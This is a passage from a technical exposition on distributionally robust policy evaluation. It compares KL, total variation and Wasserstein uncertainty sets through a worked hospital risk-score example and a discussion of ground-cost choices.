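This is 0.150 if one training patient in a hundred has score 3, 0.372 if one in a thousand does, and 1.062 if one in a million does. It grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches zero.

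The KL divergence is infinite even when the shift is tiny. Shen and colleagues give an example of two distributions of patients' ages that differ only at ages 55 and 60, and the KL divergence between them is infinite. An environment in which one patient in a million moved from score 0 to score 3 would also lie outside every KL set, although its expected cost would differ from the training cost by less than 0.00001.

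### Losing the guarantee and getting a wrong number

The guarantee does not cover an environment outside the set, but the bound may still exceed that environment's true cost. In the risk-score example, every radius above 0.150 gives a KL bound above the true cost under $Q$, which is 2.0. This is not guaranteed in general, because the KL bound does not depend on the cost at score 3. If that cost were 40 instead of 9, the true cost under $Q$ would be 5.1, but every KL bound would stay the same.

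The bound also never exceeds 4, the highest cost under $P$, which it reaches at a radius of $\log 5$, about 1.61. Any environment in which more than four in nine patients have score 3 has an expected cost above 4, so every KL bound around $P$ is too low for it.

This ceiling is lower than it would be in some applications because the example uses the average cost at each score. Blanchet and colleagues use individual patients' costs and assume that every possible cost can occur in every context, so their ceiling is the highest possible cost $M$. A very large radius then gives a bound close to $M$, which is always valid but uninformative.

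An analyst can also recover a guarantee by assuming something about costs instead of contexts. The KL dual depends on $P$ only through the distribution of costs, so the bound holds if the new cost distribution lies within the radius of the old one, even if the log contains no patients of the new kind. With binary costs, though, this assumption is almost the same as the conclusion. To apply the earlier worst-case failure rate of 20.7% to unfamiliar patients, for example, the analyst has to assume that their failure rate is at most 20.7%.

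### Contexts and actions that the log lacks

A context may be missing from a log because the old population did not contain it. For example, a trial that excludes unconscious patients will never record one, however long it runs. Absolute continuity keeps environments with such patients out of a KL set, but a Wasserstein set can include them. Evaluating a policy in those environments still requires a cost for these patients, which the log cannot supply.

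Shen and colleagues' objection to KL sets is sound, but their theory for Wasserstein sets does not fully cover new environments with different support. Their error bounds assume a finite, known list of contexts, each with probability at least $p > 0$ in the training population, so that population must already contain every context. Every distribution over the list is then absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, and its KL divergence from $P$ is at most $\log(1/p)$.

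A context may also be missing from the log by chance. If one patient in a thousand has a certain context, a log of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of containing no such patient. The stroke data that Shen and colleagues used had 9,936 distinct contexts, but the reduced training set had only 4,340 patients, so it lacked at least 5,596 of the contexts. The problem is worse with continuous measurements, since two samples from the same continuous distribution share no points.

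Whether these gaps matter depends on the centre of the set. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) points out that a KL set around a discrete distribution contains no continuous distributions. A set centred on the sample therefore excludes even the continuous population that produced the sample. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) extends the point to the wider family of f-divergences, where a set around a sample can include a continuous population only if it includes every distribution.

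Blanchet and colleagues centre their KL set on the true population and use the log only to estimate the dual, whereas Shen and colleagues describe KL sets as typically centred on the sample. When the set is centred on the population, the worst-case value is a property of the population. If the log misses part of the population by chance, this adds sampling error but doesn't change which environments the set contains.

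A set centred on the sample can give a valid bound on the cost in an unchanged environment. Liu and colleagues explain that the margin it adds to the sample average can cover sampling error even though the set does not contain the true distribution. But the set does not protect against a new environment with different contexts.

Finally, the log may contain a context but no examples of a particular action in that context. Suppose a ward never gives heparin to unconscious patients, and an analyst wants to evaluate a rule that does. KL and Wasserstein sets for costs both start from the distribution of costs after that treatment and then make it worse, but the analyst has no records from which to estimate that distribution. This is why Blanchet and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both require overlap. Without it, the analyst must extrapolate with an outcome model, assume the highest possible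 cost, or collect new data.

### Equal KL divergence at different distances

KL divergence also ignores how far apart contexts are, a fault that remains even when both environments contain the same contexts. It compares only the probabilities of each context under $Q$ and $P$. If every patient with score 2 had score 20 instead, in both environments, the divergence would be the same.

Shen and colleagues illustrate this with distributions of a patient risk index, where a higher index means a sicker patient. Two new environments, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, both have a KL divergence of 0.21 from the training distribution, but their Wasserstein distances are 2.07 and 1.42, respectively. A KL set contains both environments or neither, whereas a Wasserstein set with a radius between 1.42 and 2.07 contains only $Q_2$.

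The figure shows that KL divergence does not measure distance, but it does not show that this makes KL bounds worse. The more distant environment, $Q_1$, has fewer high-risk patients than $Q_2$ or the training distribution. Including a milder environment in a KL set cannot raise the worst-case value, so it does not make the bound worse.

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) gives an example where the fault does matter. A camera loses some contrast, so black pixels come out slightly lighter and white pixels slightly darker. The nominal distribution is the histogram of grey levels in the resulting image. The paper compares it with the histograms of the true image and of an image too dark to show much detail.

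| Image | KL divergence from the nominal histogram | Wasserstein distance (not squared) |
|---|---|---|
| True image | 5.05 | 30.7 |
| Very dark image | 2.33 | 84.0 |

Any KL set large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. Guarding against the real distortion therefore means also guarding against an irrelevant one, which may make the decision too cautious. A Wasserstein set with a radius between 30.7 and 84.0 includes the true image but excludes the dark one.

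The example suits Wasserstein distance because the camera changes each pixel's grey level by a limited amount. A medical equivalent is a blood-pressure monitor that reads five points too high. If a hospital instead starts admitting more patients from a nearby nursing home, the same kinds of patient arrive in different proportions, and reweighting describes the change naturally.

### Binning and smoothing

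One way to address the support problem is to sort contexts into bins, which Gao and Kleywegt describe as the typical setup for divergence-based sets. If every bin is wide enough to contain some logged patients, chance gaps in the sample no longer make the divergence infinite. For both the KL and the Wasserstein methods, Shen and colleagues grouped age and blood pressure into bins of width 10 and used decision trees to pool the costs of similar patients.

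Binning works less well when the training distribution lacks a context, because it can hide that the context is missing. Suppose an analyst puts scores 2 and 3 in one bin. The training distribution gives the three bins probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new environment gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The KL divergence between the binned distributions is only 0.032. But every logged patient in the top bin has score 2, so the analyst assigns the bin a cost of 4. The KL bound at a radius of 0.032 is 1.50, well below the true cost of 2.0, even though the radius equals the divergence between the binned distributions.

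The bound fails because the average cost in the top bin has risen from 4 to 5.67. Binning has turned part of the context shift into a cost shift. A separate KL set for costs could allow for the increase only if the log contained costs above 4 in that bin.

Another option is to add noise to the nominal distribution so that it gives some probability to contexts outside the log. In the risk-score example, the analyst could assign a small probability to score 3. The table shows the radius needed to include $Q$ and the worst-case value at that radius.

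| Share assigned to score 3 | Radius needed to include $Q$ | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.150 | 2.25 |
| 0.1% | 0.372 | 2.61 |
| 0.0001% | 1.062 | 3.56 |

All three bounds are valid for $Q$, whose true cost is 2.0. However, the analyst must know that score 3 costs 9 and must choose the share. A smaller share requires a larger radius, which also lets the worst case reweight the familiar scores more heavily. With a share of one in a million, most of the increase comes from moving patients to score 2, which the original KL set already allowed.

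Liu and colleagues smooth more systematically by combining KL divergence with either Wasserstein or Lévy–Prokhorov distance, both of which account for how far apart points lie. They seek a bound that holds for every decision at once, with a probability of failure that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. For distributions on finitely many points, an ordinary KL set achieves this and is the smallest closed convex set that does. For infinitely many points, they construct a continuous loss for which the ordinary KL bound does not achieve the required rate, and they prove that their smoothed version does. These results concern sampling error in an unchanged environment, so they do not establish how much smoothing a new hospital would require.

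The way an analyst combines the two distances also matters. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) considers sets that limit a weighted sum of the two:

$$(1-\beta)\,W(Q,P)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \beta>0.$$

Here $W$ is the transport distance and $P$ is the sample. Neither term can be negative, so a finite sum requires a finite KL divergence. Every distribution in the set must therefore put all its probability on the observed points. Adding a Wasserstein term in this way changes which reweightings of those points the set includes, but it does not add any new points.

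### Divergences that allow new contexts

For discrete contexts, KL and the other f-divergences have the form

$$D_\phi(Q,P)=\sum_x P(x)\,\phi\Big(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\Big),$$

where $\phi$ is convex and $\phi(1)=0$. At a context with $P(x)=0$, the term becomes $Q(x)$ times the limit of $\phi(s)/s$ as $s$ grows. This limit is the price of putting one unit of probability on a new context.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) lists how much each unit of probability placed on new contexts adds to several divergences. The amount is infinite for KL and for the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence. It is 1/2 for total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, and 1 for the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, also called Burg entropy. Sets based on total variation or reverse KL can therefore include environments with new contexts.

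*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) presents the ability to include new support as the crucial advantage of Wasserstein sets over this whole family of divergences. The comparison holds because the paper's definition of the divergences requires absolute continuity. Much of the literature imposes the same condition, even for total variation, which does not require it. Shen and colleagues note that the 2022 paper still assumes absolute continuity for contexts, so using Wasserstein distance for costs does not by itself allow for new kinds of patient.

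Without the extra condition, total variation handles the risk-score example well. The new environment is at a total variation distance of 0.1 from $P$, and the worst case at that radius moves 10% of patients from score 0 to the possible score with the highest cost. If the highest possible score is 3, the bound is $1.1+0.1\cdot9=2.0$, which equals the true cost.

The result changes if the analyst allows higher scores. The next table keeps the cost at $x^2$ and the radii fixed. The reverse KL radius of 0.112 is the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ in the example, and the KL radius happens to give the true cost.

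| Highest score allowed | Its cost | KL, radius 0.150 | Total variation, radius 0.1 | Reverse KL, radius 0.112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 11.6 |

The KL bound does not change because the KL set excludes all the new scores. The other two sets solve the support problem, but they do not account for how far away a new context is. Their bounds rise steeply because putting probability on a score of 10 uses no more of the radius than putting it on a score of 3.

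Citing earlier work, Gao and Kleywegt give a general version of this result for divergences that stay finite when a distribution puts probability on new outcomes. If the possible outcomes all have different losses, the worst-case distribution adds at most one new outcome, the one with the largest loss. The bound can therefore depend heavily on where the analyst ends the list of possible outcomes, which is often arbitrary.

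Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the problem with a shop that must choose its stock before it knows demand, and that loses one unit of money for each item too many or too few. Demand lies between 0 and 100, and the shop has 50 or 500 past observations. They set the radius so that each set contains the true distribution with a probability above 95%. With reverse KL, the worst-case distribution has a spike at a demand of 100, which is especially large with 50 observations, while the Wasserstein worst case has no such spike. This supports their claim that the Wasserstein worst case is more realistic, but they compare only the shapes of the distributions, not the shop's resulting losses.

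Ignoring distance can be reasonable when an analyst knows nothing about the new contexts. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* relates total variation sets to Huber's contamination model, in which a fixed fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary source. A hospital could extend a KL bound the same way. If it expects at most a tenth of its new patients to have unfamiliar contexts, it can apply the KL bound to the other nine-tenths and assume the worst possible outcome for the unfamiliar tenth.

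In the risk-score example, the new environment's patients with scores 0 to 2 have a KL divergence of 0.0062 from $P$, and the worst-case value at that radius is 1.27. If the highest possible cost is 9, the combined bound is $0.9\cdot1.27+0.1\cdot9$, or about 2.04, just above the true cost of 2.0. If the highest possible cost is 100, the bound rises to about 11.1. The hospital would have to accept that bound even if it knew that its unfamiliar patients were only slightly sicker than those in its log.

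## Wasserstein uncertainty sets and the geometry of the support

Wasserstein distance measures a shift by how far the probability moves. A small shift to a neighbouring context therefore uses little of the uncertainty set's radius, even if nobody in the training population has that context. This lets a hospital use the knowledge that its unfamiliar patients are only slightly sicker than those in its log.

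### Couplings and the ground cost

A coupling $\sigma$ describes a plan for turning $P$ into $Q$. It is a joint distribution over pairs $(x,\zeta)$ that specifies how much probability to move from each context $x$ to each context $\zeta$. Its first marginal $\sigma_1$ is $P$ and its second marginal $\sigma_2$ is $Q$, so the total moved out of each $x$ matches $P$ and the total moved into each $\zeta$ matches $Q$.

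The ground cost $c(x,\zeta)$ is the price of moving one unit of probability from $x$ to $\zeta$. The Wasserstein distance is the price of the cheapest plan:

$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\sigma}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\,c(x,\zeta):\ \sigma_1=P,\ \sigma_2=Q\big\}.$$

Shen and colleagues use the squared distance, $c(x,\zeta)=(x-\zeta)^2$. Other papers take the square root of the resulting Wasserstein distance and state the radius on that scale, so a radius of 0.3 in Shen and colleagues' units is about 0.55 in theirs.

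In the risk-score example, the share of patients at score 0 is 10 percentage points lower under $Q$ than under $P$, and the share at score 3 is 10 points higher. Moving 10% of all patients directly from score 0 to 3 has a transport cost of $0.1\cdot 3^2=0.9$. Moving 10% from score 0 to 1, another 10% from 1 to 2, and another 10% from 2 to 3 gives the same distribution with a transport cost of $0.1\cdot(1+1+1)=0.3$.

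No plan can have an average squared move below 0.3, because the mean score rises from 0.7 under $P$ to 1.0 under $Q$ and, with whole-number scores, the squared length of a move is never smaller than the number of points it adds. The Wasserstein distance from $P$ to $Q$ is therefore 0.3. The plan that achieves this minimum need not describe what happened to any actual patient. The distance is the same whether the shift from $P$ to $Q$ happened because a few very sick people arrived or because many people got a little sicker.

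### Deriving the dual

Let $f(x)$ be the policy's expected cost in context $x$. Take any $Q$ in the set, a coupling $\sigma$ whose price is at most $\varepsilon$, and any $\lambda\ge0$. Subtracting and adding the same transport term gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\big(f(\zeta)-\lambda(x-\zeta)^2\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma(x-\zeta)^2 .$$

The last term is at most $\varepsilon\lambda$. The other term cannot exceed what it would be if the probability at every $x$ went to its best possible destination. The expected cost under $Q$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon\lambda$ plus the mean of that best value. Choosing the $\lambda$ that makes this bound lowest gives the dual:

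$$\sup_{W(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q(f)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\varepsilon\lambda+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big(\sup_{\zeta}\big(f(\zeta)-\lambda(x-\zeta)^2\big)\Big)\Big\}.$$

The argument so far shows only that the left side is no larger than the right. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) proves equality by treating the worst-case value as a function of the radius. This function is concave because an equal mixture of one distribution within radius $\varepsilon_1$ and another within $\varepsilon_2$ lies within the average of the two radii, and its expected cost is the average of theirs.

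A concave curve is the lower edge of all the straight lines that lie on or above it. The lowest such line with slope $\lambda$ has an intercept equal to the highest value that expected cost minus $\lambda$ times the amount of transport can reach when transport is unlimited. Without a shared limit, the best destination for each starting context doesn't depend on the others, so the intercept is the expectation in the dual. Minimising over $\lambda$ picks the line that is lowest at the chosen radius.

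The proof also shows that the minimizing $\lambda$ is the rate at which the worst-case value rises as the radius grows. It is also the penalty on moving probability at which the worst case moves exactly as much as the radius allows.

The result holds for any nominal distribution and almost any ground cost, provided the radius is positive and a technical measurability condition holds. A finite list of contexts always satisfies that condition. The ground cost does not have to be a true distance. For example, squared distance violates the triangle inequality, since the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2.

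In the KL dual, $\lambda$ sets how strongly the worst case reweights high-loss outcomes. In the Wasserstein dual, $\lambda$ multiplies distance, so a high $\lambda$ keeps probability close to where it started. The Wasserstein dual also has an inner maximisation for each $x$, which takes a lot of computation when there are many contexts. This maximisation requires the value of $f$ everywhere probability could move, including at contexts absent from the log.

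If costs lie between 0 and $f_{\max}$, the search for $\lambda$ can stop at $f_{\max}/\varepsilon$, because beyond that point the term $\varepsilon\lambda$ alone exceeds the highest possible cost.

### The risk-score example in full

Suppose the possible scores are 0 to 3 and the analyst knows that score 3 costs 9. The table lists every upward move and the expected cost it adds per unit of transport.

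| Move | Rise in cost | Squared distance | Rise per unit of transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 to 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 to 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 to 3 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

If $\lambda$ is above 5, no move is worth its price, and the expression in the dual is $1.1+\varepsilon\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is between 3 and 5, only the move from 2 to 3 is worthwhile. The inner maximum is then 0 at score 0, 1 at score 1 and $9-\lambda$ at score 2, which gives

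$$\varepsilon\lambda+0.3\cdot1+0.2\,(9-\lambda)=2.1+(\varepsilon-0.2)\lambda .$$

At a radius of $\varepsilon=0.1$, this falls until $\lambda=5$ and then rises as $1.1+\varepsilon\lambda$, so its minimum is 1.6. The worst case moves 10% of patients from score 2 to score 3, which uses the whole radius and adds $0.1\cdot5$ to the original cost of 1.1.

At a radius of 0.3, the expression $2.1+0.1\lambda$ increases between $\lambda=3$ and $\lambda=5$, so the minimum is at $\lambda=3$ or below. Just below $\lambda=3$, moving patients from score 1 to score 2 also becomes worthwhile, and the expression becomes $3.0+(\varepsilon-0.5)\lambda=3.0-0.2\lambda$, which decreases as $\lambda$ rises to 3. The minimum is therefore 2.4, at $\lambda=3$. Moving all the patients with score 2 to score 3 uses 0.2 of the radius, and the remaining 0.1 moves a third of the patients with score 1 to score 2.

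| Radius | $\lambda$ | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.67 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| 5.9 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.0 |

The set with radius 0.3 contains $Q$, so its bound of 2.4 is guaranteed to be at least $Q$'s true cost of 2.0. The bound is 0.4 too high because the set also contains distributions that are just as close to $P$ but concentrate the change where it raises the cost most. The smaller radius gives a bound of 1.6, which is too low. A radius of 0.18 would give a bound of exactly 2.0, but only by coincidence, because $Q$ would still lie outside the set.

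A KL set of radius 0.049 also gave a worst-case value of 1.6, but by shifting weight from scores 0 and 1 to score 2. The Wasserstein worst case keeps the weights on scores 0 and 1 unchanged and moves half of the sickest patients from score 2 to score 3. Neither set contains the other's worst case. The KL worst case is about 0.24 from $P$ in Wasserstein distance, well outside a radius of 0.1. The Wasserstein worst case puts patients at score 3, where $P$ has none, so its KL divergence from $P$ is infinite.

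The simple form of these distributions is typical. Gao and Kleywegt show that for a set centred on $N$ equally weighted records, if a worst-case distribution exists, one exists with at most $N+1$ points, in which at most one record is split between two places. If the log held ten patients in the proportions of $P$, a radius of 0.1 would move one whole patient from score 2 to score 3, and a radius of 0.05 would move half of one patient's weight.

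### Squared and unsquared distance

The total variation bound in this example rose from 2.0 to 11.1 when the analyst raised the highest possible score from 3 to 10. With squared distance and a radius of 0.3, the Wasserstein bound stays at 2.4 however many whole-number scores the analyst adds. Moving a patient from a score of 2 to 10 adds 96 to the cost but uses 64 units of transport, or 1.5 per unit. The worst case does not include this move because other moves add more cost per unit.

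This stability depends on squaring the distance. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) uses the unsquared distance and notes that raising it to a power $p\ge1$ gives a family of alternatives. With the unsquared distance, $Q$ is still 0.3 from $P$, but the bounds are different.

| Highest score allowed | Squared distance, radius 0.3 | Unsquared distance, radius 0.3 |
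|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.7 |

In the last row, the worst case under unsquared distance moves just under 4% of patients from score 2 to score 10. If there were no highest score, the bound under unsquared distance would be infinite at any positive radius. Moving an ever smaller share of patients ever further can use the same amount of transport, but it raises the expected cost without limit because cost grows with the square of the score. Squared distance would also give an infinite bound if costs grew with the cube. When costs have an upper limit, the bound is always finite, but if the ground cost grows much more slowly than the costs do, the worst case will still move a few patients to the most extreme context on the list.

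### Worst-case costs, then worst-case contexts

So far the cost in each context has stayed fixed. To allow for cost shifts as well, Shen and colleagues apply the dual twice, as Mu and colleagues did with KL sets. Let $\xi$ be the outcome of a treatment, such as the patient's blood pressure afterwards, and let $y_{x,a}(\xi)$ be a known function that converts $\xi$ into a cost.

The calculation starts with the worst-case cost of each action in each context:

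$$m(x,a)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\varepsilon_c\lambda+\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P_{x,a}}\Big(\sup_{\zeta}\big(y_{x,a}(\zeta)-\lambda(\xi-\zeta)^2\big)\Big)\Big\}.$$

It then uses these costs to find the worst mix of contexts:

$$V_{\mathrm{wc}}(\pi)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\varepsilon_x\lambda+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_X}\Big(\sup_{\zeta}\Big(\sum_a\pi(a\mid\zeta)\,m(\zeta,a)-\lambda(x-\zeta)^2\Big)\Big)\Big\}.$$

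The two values of $\lambda$ are separate, and in the first step the analyst finds a new one for every context-action pair. In the second step, the policy's probabilities depend on the destination $\zeta$, so a patient who becomes sicker receives the treatment the policy prescribes for sicker patients.

With binary costs, the first step raises a failure probability of $p$ to $p+\varepsilon_c$, up to a maximum of 1, because turning a good outcome into a bad one uses one unit of transport and adds one unit of cost. At a radius of 0.05, failure rates of 10% and 12% become 15% and 17%. The KL rates at the same radius were 20.7% and 23.4%, although the radius has a different meaning in each set.

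A similar rule holds when the outcome is the cost itself and can take any real value. Şen, Hu and Kuhn (2026), in *Multistage Conditional Compositional Optimization*, restate the two-step problem and give the first step in closed form. In the squared units used here, it is

$$m(x,a)=\mu(x,a)+\sqrt{\varepsilon_c}.$$

Raising every cost by $\sqrt{\varepsilon_c}$ uses exactly $\varepsilon_c$ of squared distance. Unequal increases with the same average would use more squared distance.

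The added amount is the same for every context and action, so the second step does not change it. In the risk-score example, a cost radius of 0.04 would raise the bound from 2.4 to 2.6. Every other policy's bound would also rise by 0.2, so the ranking of policies would not change. The cost set therefore makes the bound more cautious without making the chosen policy more robust to cost shifts. It can affect the choice only if costs are near their upper limit or if the same change in outcome raises the cost more under some actions than others. For example, if an action's cost were $k$ times the outcome, the added amount would be $k\sqrt{\varepsilon_c}$.

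The first step treats each context-action pair separately, so it cannot use knowledge that links them. A hospital might know that a shortage of nurses raises the risk of bleeding on heparin but hardly affects untreated patients, yet the set would still include environments in which untreated patients do worse. It would also include environments in which a drug becomes more harmful for 70-year-olds and less harmful for 71-year-olds, because the distance between contexts limits how patients can move in the second step but not how differently neighbouring patients' costs can change in the first.

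### Units and scaling

The bounds above reflect a choice to treat a one-point rise in the risk score as one unit of distance. Suppose the hospital reports the same scores in half-points, so that 3 becomes 6. Every squared distance quadruples, and the distance from $P$ to $Q$ rises from 0.3 to 1.2, while KL divergences stay the same. An analyst who kept the radius at 0.3 would get a Wasserstein bound of about 1.48, which is below the true cost of 2.0.

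Shen and colleagues show the same sensitivity with a distribution on 51 points between 0 and 10. When they moved the last point of the training distribution to 12 without changing its probability, the KL divergence of the new environment stayed at 0.52, while its Wasserstein distance rose from 1.85 to 1.92.

With a single variable, the analyst can correct for a change of unit by multiplying the radius by the same factor as the squared distances. This doesn't work with several variables, because their relative scales matter too. Suppose a context consists of a patient's age and level of consciousness, coded 0 for alert, 1 for drowsy and 2 for unconscious. Changing a patient from alert to unconscious moves the context as far as adding two years to their age if age is in years, but as far as adding twenty years if it is in decades, and no single radius makes the two uncertainty sets equal.

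Dividing each variable by its standard deviation removes the units, but the scaled distances still depend on who was in the training data. If a trial admitted only patients between 60 and 70, the standard deviation of age would be small. A hospital's 85-year-olds would then be very far from the trial's patients in scaled distance, and the set would need a large radius to include them.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* accordingly treats the transport cost as a choice the analyst must make, along with the nominal distribution and the radius. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods in which an agent learns from rewards over many steps, list a badly specified ground cost among the modelling choices that determine whether a method works. They suggest choosing a distance that suits the task, such as route length rather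 than straight-line distance for navigation. In a hospital, there is no equally obvious way to compare a ten-year difference in age with a loss of consciousness.

### Categories

Many contexts include categories with no natural order. Shen and colleagues, for example, used data with four stroke subtypes. Coding the subtypes from 1 to 4 and squaring the differences would put the first subtype nine times as far from the last as from the second, for no medical reason. The paper gives neither the coding of its categories nor the scaling of its variables, so a reader cannot tell how much a given radius lets a patient's age or subtype change.

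Belbasi, Selvi and Wiesemann (2023), in *It's All in the Mix*, handle mixed data with a ground cost that has separate terms for numbers and categories. Leaving out their term for the outcome variable, it is

$$c\big((u,z),(u',z')\big)=\|u-u'\|+\kappa\, d(z,z').$$

Here $u$ holds the numerical variables, $z$ holds the categorical ones, and $d$ is the number of categories that differ, or a root of that number. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much a change of category counts relative to a numerical change. If age in years is the only numerical variable, $\kappa=10$ makes changing one category count as much as changing a patient's age by ten years. The drawback is that all changes within a categorical variable count the same, so becoming drowsy is as big a change as becoming unconscious.

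An infinite weight on a variable keeps its distribution fixed. Belbasi and colleagues put one on the outcome variable and let the other variables shift. A hospital that knows its proportion of men and women will not change could likewise put an infinite weight on sex.

Treating a category as an unbounded number also causes problems. *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features* (2022) examines a category coded as −1 or +1. If the method treats it as a continuous variable, the worst case can give it values that no real record could have, which makes the fitted model too conservative. Belbasi and colleagues also find that such models predict less well in practice. Shen and colleagues' method avoids impossible values because its inner maximum covers only a known, finite list of contexts, but the list does not determine the transport cost between them.

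### Variables that do not affect costs

A variable with no effect on costs can still weaken the bound. Suppose the new hospital in the risk-score example uses a different brand of scanner, coded as 1 instead of 0, and the brand does not affect any patient's outcome. Every patient now has to move one extra unit, so the distance from $P$ to $Q$ rises from 0.3 to 1.3.

An analyst who wants the uncertainty set to include $Q$ must therefore use a radius of 1.3. Changing the scanner would not raise the cost, so in the worst case the entire radius goes toward making patients sicker, and the bound rises from 2.4 to about 4.3. Contexts with dozens of recorded variables could inflate the radius in this way many times over.

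One remedy is to learn the ground cost from data. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use

$$c_\Lambda(x,\zeta)=(x-\zeta)^{\top}\Lambda\,(x-\zeta),$$

where the matrix $\Lambda$ sets the price of moving in each direction. Their method collects pairs of neighbouring records with the same outcome and pairs with different outcomes. It then chooses $\Lambda$ to make the first kind of pair as close as possible while keeping the second kind apart. If only one of two variables affects the outcome, moves along the irrelevant variable become cheap and moves along the relevant one become expensive. In the scanner example, a weight of 0.01 on the brand would reduce the distance to 0.31 and the bound to 2.43.

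Blanchet, Kang and colleagues designed this method to improve predictions on new data from the same source, and it carries some risk when the environment changes. Records from the old hospital show only which variables mattered there. If a variable seems irrelevant in the log but affects costs in the new hospital, its low weight in the transport cost lets the worst case change it almost freely, which makes the bound too high. If the learned weight of a relevant variable is too high for the chosen radius, the set may exclude the new hospital's distribution, and the bound may be too low.

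Off-policy learning compares policies, and a variable may matter for one policy but not for another, because the loss in a context depends on what the policy does there. An analyst who tuned the ground cost separately for each policy would be comparing the policies over different sets of environments.

### Close contexts with very different costs

A ground cost can also be misleading when two contexts are close but their losses are far apart. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, all the probability starts at 0, where the loss is 0, and the loss is 1 everywhere else. The worst-case value is then 1 at every positive radius, because moving the probability even slightly away from 0 raises the loss to 1.

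They also give a condition that prevents such jumps. Suppose that moving from $x$ to $\zeta$ never raises the cost by more than $\varphi(c(x,\zeta))$, where $\varphi$ is continuous and concave and $\varphi(0)=0$. The worst-case value then exceeds the ordinary mean by at most $\varphi(\varepsilon)$. In the risk-score example, no move raises the cost by more than 5 per unit of transport, so $\varphi(\varepsilon)=5\varepsilon$. This gives upper bounds on the worst-case value of 1.6 and 2.6 at radii of 0.1 and 0.3, where the exact values are 1.6 and 2.4.

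A policy can break this condition even when each treatment's cost changes smoothly with the context. Consider a rule that switches patients to a worse treatment at age 80, so that the expected cost jumps from 1 to 5. If 1% of patients are within a tenth of a year of their eightieth birthday, a radius of 0.0001 is enough to move all of them across the threshold and add 0.04 to the bound. If the analyst had recorded ages in whole years, moving the same patients from 79 to 80 would take a radius of 0.01, a hundred times as large.

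## Estimating the Wasserstein bound from logged data

The inner maximum in the Wasserstein dual requires the policy's expected cost at every context a patient could have, including contexts with no logged patients. The KL dual only reweights costs that occur in the training data, so it does not require costs at unlogged contexts.

### Costs at contexts the log lacks

In the risk-score example, the Wasserstein bound of 2.4 at a radius of 0.3 depends on the analyst knowing that a score of 3 has a cost of 9. The log does not contain this cost because nobody in the training population has that score. The table shows how the bound changes with the cost the analyst assumes for a score of 3, when the other costs are correct and 3 is still the highest score.

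| How the analyst fills the gap | Cost at score 3 | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Known cost function, $x^2$ | 9 | 2.4 |
| Highest possible cost, here 20 | 20 | 4.8 |
| Cost rises by at most 6 per point | 10 | 2.6 |
| Cost rises by at most 3 per point | 7 | 2.0 |
| Straight line fitted to the log | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Decision tree fitted to the log | 4 | 2.0 |

The last three bounds are too low because the set contains an environment whose true cost is 2.4. They are equal because the worst case can always move patients from score 1 to score 2, which adds 3 per unit of transport. Score 3 raises the bound only if its assumed cost is above 7.

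In some operations problems, it is realistic to assume that the cost function is known. The shop choosing its stock, for example, can calculate its loss at a level of demand it has never seen. In a bandit problem, however, the analyst is usually trying to learn the costs.

Shen and colleagues assume a known function from outcomes to costs. This function gives the cost of an outcome that no logged patient had, but not the probability of each outcome in a context with no logged patients. The expected cost in that context depends on those probabilities.

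They also suggest assigning the highest possible cost to outcomes missing from the log. An analyst could do the same for a whole missing context, and the bound would be safe but often very high. In the stroke study, the cost is one point for each of six complications plus three for death, so it can reach 9, while the average on the reduced training data was 0.28. A worst case that moved 3% of typical patients into unlogged contexts would nearly double the expected cost.

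An outcome model gives less extreme values, but the log provides little evidence about whether they are right. A quadratic curve and a decision tree can both match the three logged costs in the example exactly. At score 3, which is beyond the edge of the data, the curve predicts 9, while the tree repeats its last prediction of 4.

Shen and colleagues fitted one tree per treatment to the stroke data, with a maximum depth of four. A tree of that depth has at most 16 leaves, so the 9,936 contexts shared at most 16 predicted costs per treatment. In the tree for patients who received neither drug, a leaf could contain as few as two people.

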